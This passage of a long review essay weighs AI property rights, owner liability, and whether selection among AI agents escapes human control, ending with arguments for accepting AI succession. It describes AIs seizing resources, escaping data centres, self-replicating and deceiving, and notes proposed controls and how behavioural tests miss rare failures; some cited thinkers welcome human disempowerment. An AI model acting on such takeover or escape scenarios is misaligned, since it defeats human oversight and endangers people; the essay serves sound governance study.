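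The danger to humans depends on which resource the AI lacks. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A reader of the LessWrong post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which has the same title as their article, objected that copying an AI costs almost nothing, so every task will eventually have its own specialised AI. The reader also expected computing to become so efficient that an AI could outperform a human brain on very little energy.

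The reader's objection is persuasive over the long run, and selection strengthens it. An AI that kept hiring people out of habit after machines became cheaper would fall behind one that switched to machines.

The game leaves out selection because it has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", whose goals never change. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AIs as one player by noting that copies with identical goals may act as one. Competing lineages would not, and their rivalry would make a joint attack on humans harder to organise. But a bargain that suited most AIs could still break down if the few that cheated undetected grew faster than the rest.

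### Why AIs might respect the property of people they do not need

Robin Hanson argued earlier for relying on law in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own. Most experts he met at a workshop thought it very important to give robots the right values. Hanson thought it mattered more that humans and robots share laws acceptable to both.

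Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes Hanson's comparison of living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their investments if robots used the same law with humans as they used among themselves. That condition is essential because a separate law for humans would be much easier to abolish.

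A stronger AI might still want to take what people own. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a simple model in which the AI gains from theft if the property is worth more to it than the cost of taking it plus the value of what the owner would have produced. If a person's land is worth 100 to an AI, taking it costs 30 and the person would have produced 20, the AI gains 50. Law can protect the person only by raising the cost of theft by more than 50.

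In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains how robbing humans might also harm AIs. If a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. Even those that kept their property would suffer, because others would stop working and investing.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi accepts that they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also describes how the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops after 1918, then retreated within a few years because the results were so bad.

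Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one does not require AIs to want human labour. It does require AIs to depend on a shared property system, and Assadi lists three arrangements they might prefer:

- One AI owns everything, because it became so powerful that it needs nobody's cooperation. Assadi puts the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5–10%.
- AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating keep property rights for themselves. He doubts that coordination will be good enough, because even rational agents hide information and cannot always bind their future selves.
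- All AIs have property rights and no humans do. He replies that most natural divisions in the world do not lead to war, and that denying AIs rights would make this division more obvious.

The third arrangement is the hardest to rule out, and one of Assadi's examples counts against his argument. In the 1830s the United States removed the Cherokees from their land despite its treaties with them. He argues that this was a mistake even for the Americans, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars that followed were costly. That may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land, and property among white Americans remained secure enough for the economy to keep growing. A majority can sometimes rob a clearly marked minority without making its own members much more afraid of being robbed.

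Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AIs with goals of their own would want autonomy, so without rights they might copy themselves out of their developer's data centre or try to persuade people to let them own property, make contracts and bring legal claims. If the law offers no route to autonomy, the only independent AIs will be those that were good at escaping. A legal route could produce a better-behaved population, as long as most AIs preferred it and people kept catching those that did not.

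### Lineages that pay for their own growth

Letting AI agents own property could also weaken human control over their reproduction. A company that owns an agent decides whether to copy it, improve it or switch it off. An agent with its own money could rent servers and run more copies of itself, even if people would prefer another model.

Small differences in growth would then accumulate. Suppose AIs own 1% of all capital and everyone else's capital grows 5% a year.

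| Annual growth of AI-owned capital | Years until it equals everyone else's |
|---|---|
| 6% | about 485 |
| 7.5% | about 195 |
| 10% | about 99 |
| 30% | about 22 |

The calculation is the same as for the fast-growing variant in the earlier example. In the 10% case, it gives ln 99 / ln (1.10 / 1.05), or about 99 years. Halfway through that period, AIs still own only about 9%.

AIs could accumulate capital faster than people without being better investors. If everybody earned a 10% return, but people spent half of it while AIs reinvested everything, people's capital would grow by 5% a year and the AIs' by 10%. People's capital would still be about 125 times larger after 99 years, so they would be disempowered relative to the AIs but not in absolute terms.

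Reinvestment also affects which AIs succeed. Assadi suggests that even an AI that wanted only paperclips could obey the law and earn money to buy them. But every paperclip it bought would leave less for investment, and an AI that bought none would outgrow it. Property rights could therefore favour agents that value growth for its own sake, much like Carlsmith's locusts, even if every agent obeyed the law.

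Human fortunes usually shrink when heirs divide and spend them, but an AI owner might never die and leave its wealth to heirs. Medieval England had a similar problem with the Church. In 1279 Edward I restricted transfers of land to it, partly because lords collected payments when a landholder died, and the Church never died. A modern government could tax AI-owned wealth. In the 10% example, an annual tax of about 4.5% would hold the AIs' share at 1%, but only while the government could collect it.

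Salib and Goldstein recognise the danger of uncontrolled growth. They would deny AIs a right to reproduce, because copying software is so easy that AIs could soon outnumber people. They also oppose a right to self-improvement, since humans who expected AIs to become far stronger might stop honouring their other rights. Broad privacy rights would let AIs develop new abilities in secret and make it harder for humans to judge their strength, making conflict more likely. The rights they do grant would come with duties. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence. They might also have to report how they used computing power and share copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI toward uncontrollable power, even if it had done no harm yet.

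This plan leaves people in charge of breeding, but it would be hard to enforce. Agents inherit traits through prompts, memory and training data as well as through weights, so an AI forbidden to copy itself could pay a company to train a similar model, or hire another model and give it the same instructions. Regulators would have to track what AIs paid for as well as where their weights went.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become unbeatable. They still think rights would reduce the danger overall. In their model, conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would only delay it. Anyone who thinks people have a good chance of aligning or controlling such systems without granting rights has much less reason to take that risk.

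Assadi adds that rights would give companies a reason to solve alignment. An AI could keep its wages, so a company could recover its training costs only by building AIs that wanted to repay it. Only lineages that repaid their makers would get successors. This selection pressure favors repayment rather than good values in general, and it disappears once a lineage can pay for its own successors.

### Who would write the law

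AIs that owned most of the wealth might try to change the law in their favour. They would not need votes, because they could pay for lobbying, research and media.

One reply is that secure property rights have often protected people with little political power. Salib and Goldstein note that US courts enforce the contracts of non-citizen immigrants and foreign companies, and that few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. Such taxes would destroy the trade that made the rights useful. Humans might have the same protection in an economy owned mostly by AIs. Hanson has similarly argued that once contract law is well established, breaking it harms everyone who relies on it.

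These protections cover property, but people also depend on many things they do not own. A commenter on Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined that AIs might one day propose removing oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires, leaving anyone who still wanted it to pay for it. This would not be theft, because nobody owns the air.

Less extreme changes could also leave people worse off, even if no one breaks a contract. AIs running the economy might stop spending money on clean water, or tax land so heavily that only data centre operators could afford it. People would do better to secure legal claims to such necessities before AIs have enough money to oppose those claims.

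### Holding agents to the law without giving them rights

Governments could impose duties on AI agents, or on the people behind them, without letting the agents own anything.

| Approach | Who can end a lineage | Agents it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private rights with duties | Courts and regulators | Those that earn and reinvest | Owners that never die accumulate wealth |
| Law-following AI | The owner | Those that appear law-abiding in tests | Obedience may cost customers |
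| Liability through an owner | The owner | Those whose harms cost the owner little | Some owners cannot pay or are impossible to find |
| Registered agents | The registrar and the owner | Those that officials can trace | Unregistered agents may move elsewhere |

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which would be trained to want to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein say their own idea goes further, because it would let courts take money or freedoms away from an AI that misbehaved. Punishment cannot deter an agent with nothing to lose, and training avoids this problem. But training depends on solving much of alignment first, and law-abiding agents would face an alignment tax wherever illegal behaviour was profitable and hard to detect.

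Making owners liable for the damage their agents cause gives the people who control copying a reason to breed safer agents. Suppose an agent earns an extra $50 per job by cutting corners, and one job in a hundred then causes $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $100 per job, so an owner who always had to pay would stop using the agent. If victims won compensation only 40% of the time, the owner would expect to pay $40 per job and would keep the agent. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by 2.5.

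No multiplier works if the owner has no money or cannot be identified. Registration would help identify owners. Every agent would carry the name of a responsible person, and banks and server companies would refuse unregistered agents. A register could also record which model and prompts an agent came from, so that officials who found a harmful trait in one agent could trace related agents. The system would work badly if some countries hosted unregistered agents, since the agents officials most need to catch would go there.

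For today's systems, owner liability with registration looks better than giving agents rights. It keeps people in control of agents' reproduction, and lawmakers can change it if it fails. The case for rights becomes stronger if agents start acting beyond anyone's control, because fining an owner does little to deter an agent that the owner cannot stop.

### The law in late 2026

Existing law mostly follows the owner-based approach. According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems in the United States have no rights or duties of their own, and their owners may copy, modify or delete them. An agent can still arrange a purchase, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows automated programs to form contracts. Those contracts bind the people or companies using the programs.

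At least three states have banned AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also cover animals and natural features, so they are partly a response to campaigns to give legal rights to lakes and rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI from owning property or serving as a company director. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would require states with such bans to repeal them.

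California has concentrated on liability. Since January 2026, people who develop, modify or use an AI system cannot defend themselves in the state's courts by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed a law to create that status. The European Union has instead extended product liability to software, including AI. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026.

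Bans on AI personhood may not stop AI agents from controlling property, because companies are already legal persons and an agent can run a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US law even allows a limited liability company with no human members, whose founding agreement gives every decision to software. The argument is controversial, but an agent could achieve much the same with a human director who approved whatever it suggested. The company would own the servers and the director would sign the contracts, while the agent decided which systems to copy. To keep people in control of that copying, lawmakers would have to regulate who makes a company's decisions as well as who counts as a person.

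## The case that selection on AI remains under human control

Special laws for AI agents, or institutions designed to last for centuries, are worthwhile only if selection among the agents is likely to escape human control. Several writers doubt this will happen soon. They accept that AI systems vary, pass on traits and leave different numbers of descendants. But people still choose which systems to copy, and these writers see little reason for people to choose selfish ones.

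In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this case at length in reply to Hendrycks. They leave aside instrumental convergence, a separate argument that a capable AI might seek power and self-preservation even without selection, because these help with almost any goal.

### Degrees of natural selection

Two populations can both meet Lewontin's three conditions and still evolve very differently. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith maps these differences in "Darwinian spaces", where each dimension is a feature of the population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves. Textbook cases of natural selection lie close together, and marginal cases lie further out. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves without mutating, so they spread but do not evolve.

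Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the textbook cases:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random copying errors and recombination | Often deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Where traits come from | One or two parents | Many lineages, through shared code and ideas |
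| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

They think natural selection weakens when lineages borrow from one another. *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the opposite conclusion, because software that can pass code around the world in seconds could evolve much faster than animals do. Bacteria support the post on this point, since they swap resistance genes between lineages.

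The last row of the table matters most to Boudry and Friederich. A breeder can start from random mutations and still get the animal they want, because they decide which animals have offspring. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

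Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing his definition of natural selection halfway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild. Dog breeding meets the broad definition too, and it has made many dogs meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people usually leaves no descendants, because its owners kill it or stop it from breeding.

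Boudry and Friederich find it misleading to call a dog's genes selfish, or to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving it floppy ears, when the breeders' wishes already explain the ears. Much of what Hendrycks counts as selfish AI behaviour looks similar, such as an AI that spreads because companies find it cheaper than a worker.

Domestication does not make an animal or an AI safe, as Boudry and Friederich stress. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The concept is also less settled than their argument suggests. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write that domestic species arose through other kinds of interaction besides human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. Calling AI domesticated therefore proves little, and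 it is more useful to ask who can stop a particular system from being copied.

An AI that redesigned itself would no longer be subject to human selection, but Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would take over. They expect such a system to plan its own evolution. That might ease concern about blind selection, but not about the loss of human control. If many such systems competed, selection could still favor those whose plans succeeded, even if each planned carefully.

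### Customers as breeders

No one controls selection in the AI market as a breeder would, and competition can produce results that no company or customer wanted. Boudry and Friederich argue in reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

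Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from nuclear reactors and aircraft. A regulator can list the main ways a reactor fails, but general-purpose AI can cause harm in far more ways. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. Some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but none developed a desire for power.

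The examples depend on conditions that AI may lack. A plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, but an AI agent that deceives third parties may please the customer who pays for it. Governments also regulated aviation and nuclear power strictly, so their history is a better argument for regulating AI than for trusting the market.

Price's equation shows what customers would have to do to favour selfish AI. Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves depends only on how useful customers find it, so that w = a + b·u, where u is usefulness and b is positive. The selection term for selfishness, z, then becomes:

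b · Cov(u, z) / w̄

Selection spreads selfishness only if it goes together with something customers want. If selfish agents are as useful as others, selection has no effect on how common selfishness is, and if customers find them less useful, selection reduces it.

Suppose one kind of agent asks its owner before taking any large step and finishes 100 jobs a day, while another never asks and finishes 105. If their numbers grow in proportion to the jobs they finish, the second kind would go from 1% of agents to half in about 94 generations. If owners valued being asked more than five extra jobs a day, the first kind would spread instead. The outcome depends on what owners reward, which has to be measured because the existence of a market doesn't determine it.

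The economist Tyler Cowen asked for this kind of analysis in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Hendrycks had put the chance of catastrophe above 80%, and Cowen could not see how verbal arguments justified such a figure when biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted a model with two features. The first was that people spread the AIs that please them, at least in the early years. Cowen pointed out that few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, though some customers might want ruthless agents.

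The second feature is a contract that gives an AI a reason to do what its owner wants. Suppose careful work earns 200 on average but takes effort the agent values at 40, while careless work earns 100 and takes no effort. An agent on a flat wage does better by being careless. But if it pays its owner a fixed 130 and keeps the rest, it gains 30 on average from careful work and loses 30 from careless work. An agent that does not mind risk will then work carefully without supervision. One that dislikes risk will need some guaranteed pay and will shirk a little, and Cowen thought people might stop investing in AIs that shirked completely.

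These contracts work only on an AI that wants the money and can keep it, and today's agents cannot legally keep money. Cowen's objection lowers confidence in Hendrycks's figure but does not supply a better one, because Cowen did not build a model, though researchers have since built several.

### What training selects for

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the comparison with evolution fails at an earlier step. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) starts from the fact that evolution acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no young, so all its abilities evolved in the service of survival. In machine learning, selection favors parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, network designs that learn efficiently, and training procedures and data that reliably produce useful models. None of these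 scores better because a particular system stayed switched on.

Training also differs from natural selection in that even a bad version of a model provides information about how to improve it, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing contributes nothing to the next generation. And many AI products have no lasting unit that could benefit from self-preservation, since one product may call on dozens of specialised models for a moment each.

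Drexler concludes that AI systems resemble domestic animals, since both succeed by being useful and pleasing to people. But he worries that AI could become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want while weakening their judgement and their ability to act for themselves. Social media algorithms held people's attention, as their makers selected them to do, and he blames them for addiction and polarisation.

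Drexler's argument is stronger for training than for what happens afterwards. A company that runs 1,000 sales agents and copies the ten best sellers is selecting whole agents, including their prompts and memories. He acknowledges something like this in a footnote, warning that economic pressure on AI or corporate entities could produce self-preserving behaviour. He thinks design and governance can address this risk because it comes from particular conditions, not from intelligence itself.

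In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel adds that language models pick up human values along with human knowledge. He argues that living things have drives because they must constantly maintain themselves or die, whereas a language model has nothing to maintain and takes its goals from its users. It also learns by predicting what people would write, and people rarely write that killing the innocent is fine. He concludes that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would not propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

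Drexler is less confident about the training data, because it also describes people who seek power and fear death, and he expects models to reproduce these patterns in some contexts. Heylighen warns that the pressure to be useful makes chatbots flatter their users, and he cites cases in which chatbots encouraged delusions or suicide. His reassurance also rests on AI having no history of competing to survive, so it would not extend to a population of agents that had one.

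### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues published their warning about evolvable AI in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Boudry replied with an essay for Quillette in May and a commentary in PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", in July. The commentary condenses his longer post, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Müller and colleagues described some current research as moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Their most advanced example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replied that people chose the tests, which measure how well an agent fixes bugs and solves programming problems. An agent has offspring by scoring well on those tests, so people are still acting as breeders.

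He also answered their point that companies breed AI for intelligence, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, he wrote, and the programs are no harder to control. This shows that a program can gain ability without gaining a tendency to escape. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while an agent that can write code and rent servers would have the means to act on such a tendency if it ever developed one.

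Another dispute was over open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Müller and colleagues thought that selection by so many people with different aims looked more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compared these users to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. He thought the users' varied tastes made it less likely that AI everywhere would evolve in the same selfish direction. Some users will breed AI to defraud or addict people, but he blamed that harm on human intentions, as with cigarettes.

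This is a good answer to the claim that selection has become blind. It matters less to the victims, because a population of fraudulent agents can do great damage even if a human bred each one. Such a population is also harder to correct than a single company's product, because no one can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

Müller and colleagues replied that when society could collapse, the only acceptable policy is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They added that breeding can fail because people judge AI by its outward behaviour, and that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. If they are right about the trade-off, selection for usefulness would also favour agents that are harder to control.

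One worry about tests of a model's outward behavior is that they can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss the failure about 90% of the time. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

They also argued that deception could become dangerous without having evolved. It could emerge from training and give an AI leverage over people, which would help the AI copy itself. Only then would uncontrolled evolution begin. They cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability.

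Boudry and Friederich had objected to evolutionary stories about deception. They argued that an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. The sequence that Müller and colleagues describe avoids this objection, since a flaw in training could lead an AI to copy itself, and any selfishness would evolve later.

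In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects the appeal to precaution because it counts the dangers of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. He blames this thinking for opposition to nuclear power that kept dirtier coal and gas plants running, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks might justify a special rule. Some of the precaution he criticises is stricter than the official principle, which calls only for cost-effective measures. But planning for the worst outcome that any expert considers possible could justify almost any cost.

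Boudry conceded that people may soon have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, without being able to see how it works inside, but said this was true of all breeding until recently. The comparison leaves out scale, since a developer who misjudges a model may release the same flaw in millions of copies, whereas a misjudged dog endangers the people near it.

He also denied that today's models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic a predator's eyes doesn't know that they do, but its genes spread because the mimicry fools other animals. Boudry argued that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving people. That would be false of a sales agent that a company copied because its false claims sold more, though it may be true of a chatbot that makes things up. One reader of his post objected that agents already pursue goals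 for about an hour at a time, and expected them to keep coherent goals over long periods soon. That reader and another pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### If some AI went feral

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich wrote that truly Darwinian competition among superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He also accepts that attempts to wipe out such agents would favour the hardiest ones.

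He disagrees about how bad this would be. Virus writers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects a similar arms race, in which obedient AI systems hunt down the feral ones. Humans did exterminate many large animals, but he notes that those animals had no equally intelligent allies.

A commenter on Boudry's earlier post added that feral dogs are still friendlier than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. Escaped AI might likewise keep some of its trained behavior. How long that behavior lasted would depend on the number of generations, and agents that copied themselves every hour would go through more generations in a month than dogs have in several centuries.

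### Thresholds for evolvability

If the danger begins when people lose control of reproduction, somebody has to be able to tell when that is happening. In a separate letter to PNAS on 10 July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed checking an AI agent and everything connected to it for five properties:

| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | Whether the system can start new copies of itself |
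| Heredity | Whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions |
| Variation | Whether the system can rewrite, retrain or merge its parts |
| Selection | Whether rewards, sales, user attention or evasion determine which versions continue |
| Access | Whether it can use browsers, cloud servers, robots or an organisation's procedures |

The first four together form an evolutionary loop, and the fifth affects how far it could spread. Rana and Singh think such checks are becoming urgent, and give the example of Continual Harness, a recent system whose agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs.

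They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and the reward models used in training. They would also set conditions for release. An agent could not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would run in an isolated environment and carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. A separate system would log the variant's riskiest actions, and developers would have to show that they could still shut the variant down in unfamiliar conditions.

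Most of these are yes-or-no rules, and regulators would also need a way to judge how serious a breach was. Epidemiologists judge outbreaks by the average number of people each patient infects. For AI, regulators could use the average number of unauthorised copies each copy makes before someone removes it. Over 44 generations, an outbreak of 1,000 copies would shrink to about ten if that number were 0.9, but grow to about 66,000 if it were 1.1. Inspectors could stop the outbreak without finding every copy, as long as they kept the number below one and the agents did not evolve ways to raise it.

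### What this view would change

Someone who accepts this position would add a few inexpensive measures to present safety work and otherwise keep current priorities. Governments would ban the release of self-replicating agents, and developers would test for evolvability and keep lineage records. Alignment would remain central, partly because Boudry's defence against feral AI depends on AI systems that reliably obey. Harm from AI that pleases its users too well would deserve more attention than a struggle for survival among machines. Building institutions to govern selection for centuries would not be urgent.

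Boudry and Friederich's argument also implies that certain evidence should change these priorities. The clearest would be agents that kept copying themselves without anyone's approval. Another example would be selfish behaviour that increased across generations even though developers were selecting against it.

Waiting for such evidence is reasonable when people can still reverse their decisions. Waiting is riskier with open-weight models, because a developer can revoke a signature only on systems that check it, and anyone with the weights can remove the check. If monitoring later showed that an open model had begun to evolve on its own, its developer could not withdraw it. Even those who think selection is safely under human control therefore have reason to test a model for evolvability before publishing its weights.

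## The case for accepting or adapting to competitive selection

Boudry and Friederich think people can keep deciding which AI systems reproduce. Others expect people to lose that power whatever they do, and some would welcome this. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, writes in his Hyperdimensional essay *The Silent Consensus* that he often hears people in the technology industry say, usually in whispers, that humans will inevitably stop being the main force in world affairs. He notes that they disagree about whether this would be good.

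Three views are easy to confuse here:

- Fatalism: nobody can stop competition from deciding which AI systems and values prevail.
- Endorsement: the outcome of that competition is good, or good enough to welcome.
- Adaptation: nobody can stop the competition, so people should prepare for it.

Someone who thinks the outcome is inevitable may still hate it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. This was not his "preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative and feared human extinction more. By contrast, someone who endorses the outcome may think people could still prevent it, and so have a reason to help bring it about.

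### The argument that nobody can stop it

Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and run its factories better than people could. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them. When owners throughout the economy do the same, the result is gradual disempowerment. Ball despises this conclusion but admits he finds it difficult to describe how people would stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines.

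Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a more general argument in an interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation controls the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

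The fourth step is a claim about selection, and the evidence for it is mixed. Humans dominate less intelligent species, but the most intelligent people do not usually run countries or own most of the wealth. Sutton's conclusion also covers two very different outcomes for people alive at the time, because he expects power to pass either to AI or to "augmented humans", people who have improved their own minds with technology. He accepts that some versions would be worse than others, so people still have a lot to decide even if all four steps are right.

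The biophysicist Gregory Stock is more dismissive of attempts to intervene. *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026) lists precautions that researchers proposed after the release of ChatGPT, such as isolating AI during development, forbidding it to write code and slowing progress. Stock concludes that they "will obviously never happen", because they conflict with what AI companies do. This is persuasive about a ban on writing code, one of the industry's main products, but less so about isolating a dangerous system during tests, which costs a company far less.

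Even if people can't stop selection in the end, they may be able to change how long it takes. The variant with a 1% advantage in the earlier example needed about 694 generations to reach half the population. A fine that halved its advantage would raise this to about 1,385 generations, and removing 99 of every 100 of its copies at the start would raise it to about 1,157. The fine would add almost two years if each generation lasted a day, and about 345 years if each lasted six months.

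People could use that time to influence which AI lineages are common when competition becomes intense, and whether those who lose their jobs have savings and legal rights. The fatalist argument addresses neither. It can also be self-fulfilling, since a developer who is sure no rival will show restraint has little reason to show any.

### Why some people would welcome it

Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, recommends embracing the creation of designed beings "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and gives several reasons. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also places AI in a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Finally, people can have children without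 understanding how intelligence works, but they could understand a designed mind and change it deliberately.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison in 1988, when he called intelligent machines our "mind children". Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

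Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to them. He noted that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution both brought change, and he would want to know which kind to expect. He added that parents who don't plan their children's careers still teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that any values are universal but agreed that teaching general principles was reasonable.

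Selection further weakens the comparison between AIs and children. A company might make many variants of an AI sales agent and keep the ones that sell best, whereas parents don't select among their children this way. The comparison fits a carefully designed and trained AI much better than it fits a population of AIs shaped by a market.

Sutton also wants change to be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because people can only consent to something they can refuse. The owners in Ball's example are free to keep their human managers, but they may lose the company if they do.

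The philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Sutton. Mind Matters (2026) quotes his claim that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and a commentator who says Land finds this joyous. According to the commentator, Land cares about knowledge of reality, even inhuman knowledge, and people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Carlsmith describes him as believing that capitalism's purpose is to maximise power and that this process has already begun. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that emerged in 2022, also values the growth of intelligence through markets and technology, though many of its supporters expect people to benefit.

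Land does not claim that competition will favour human values, so evidence that it destroys them does not refute his view. But he has to value intelligence or power for its own sake, and success in competition cannot show that either is valuable in itself. A comment on *Alignment and succession*, a post about this ideology, suggests that a formula for value is flawed if it gives its highest score to a uniform cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers. Measures of complexity can have this flaw, because no short program can reproduce a random table. The same discussion leaves open the possibility that some successors could be an improvement.

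Robin Hanson offers a milder reason for acceptance. He argues that our distant descendants would have values we find strange even without AI, so strange values are not a drawback specific to AI. Forethought has published a related argument that a world which locked in roughly today's values would probably miss out on almost all of its potential value.

These are good reasons not to freeze present values, but the speed and cause of the change also matter. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's values. After ten human generations, or about 250 years, 90% of the original values would remain. AI agents that produced a new generation every day would have less than 3% left after one year. People might also accept a change that their descendants reached by careful thought, but reject one that spread because it helped agents win customers.

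Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity, asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor". His endorsement of succession is conditional, since an AI could win every competition and still be unworthy. The cosmologist Martin Rees suggested consciousness as one possible condition in an interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Carlsmith instead proposed a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly, with no single machine taking humanity's place.

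Some critics would object to AI replacing humans even if the AI had excellent values. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts the evolution of humans from apes with an imaginary case in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over, but the chimps have still been replaced, however well the llamas behave. The essay still accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost certain.

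Ball objects that people built the civilisation AI is learning from, and that nobody loses their rights because a neighbour has better judgement. He sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change this. This is a strong argument for keeping people's rights, but it leaves out how people could enforce them.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* looks instead at why the idea spreads. People who build AI while believing it could be disastrous feel a painful tension, so they are drawn to stories in which they are heroes and the future is good. The popularity of successionism among AI developers is therefore weak evidence that it is right, though this does not prove it false. The essay mentions other beliefs that relieve the same tension, such as the idea that the good guys should build AI first.

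### When competition might produce recognisable values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more hopeful argument in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system becomes all-powerful, with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. He agrees that nearly everything depends on aligning the dominant system if there is only one, but he doubts that competition among many would remove everything people value.

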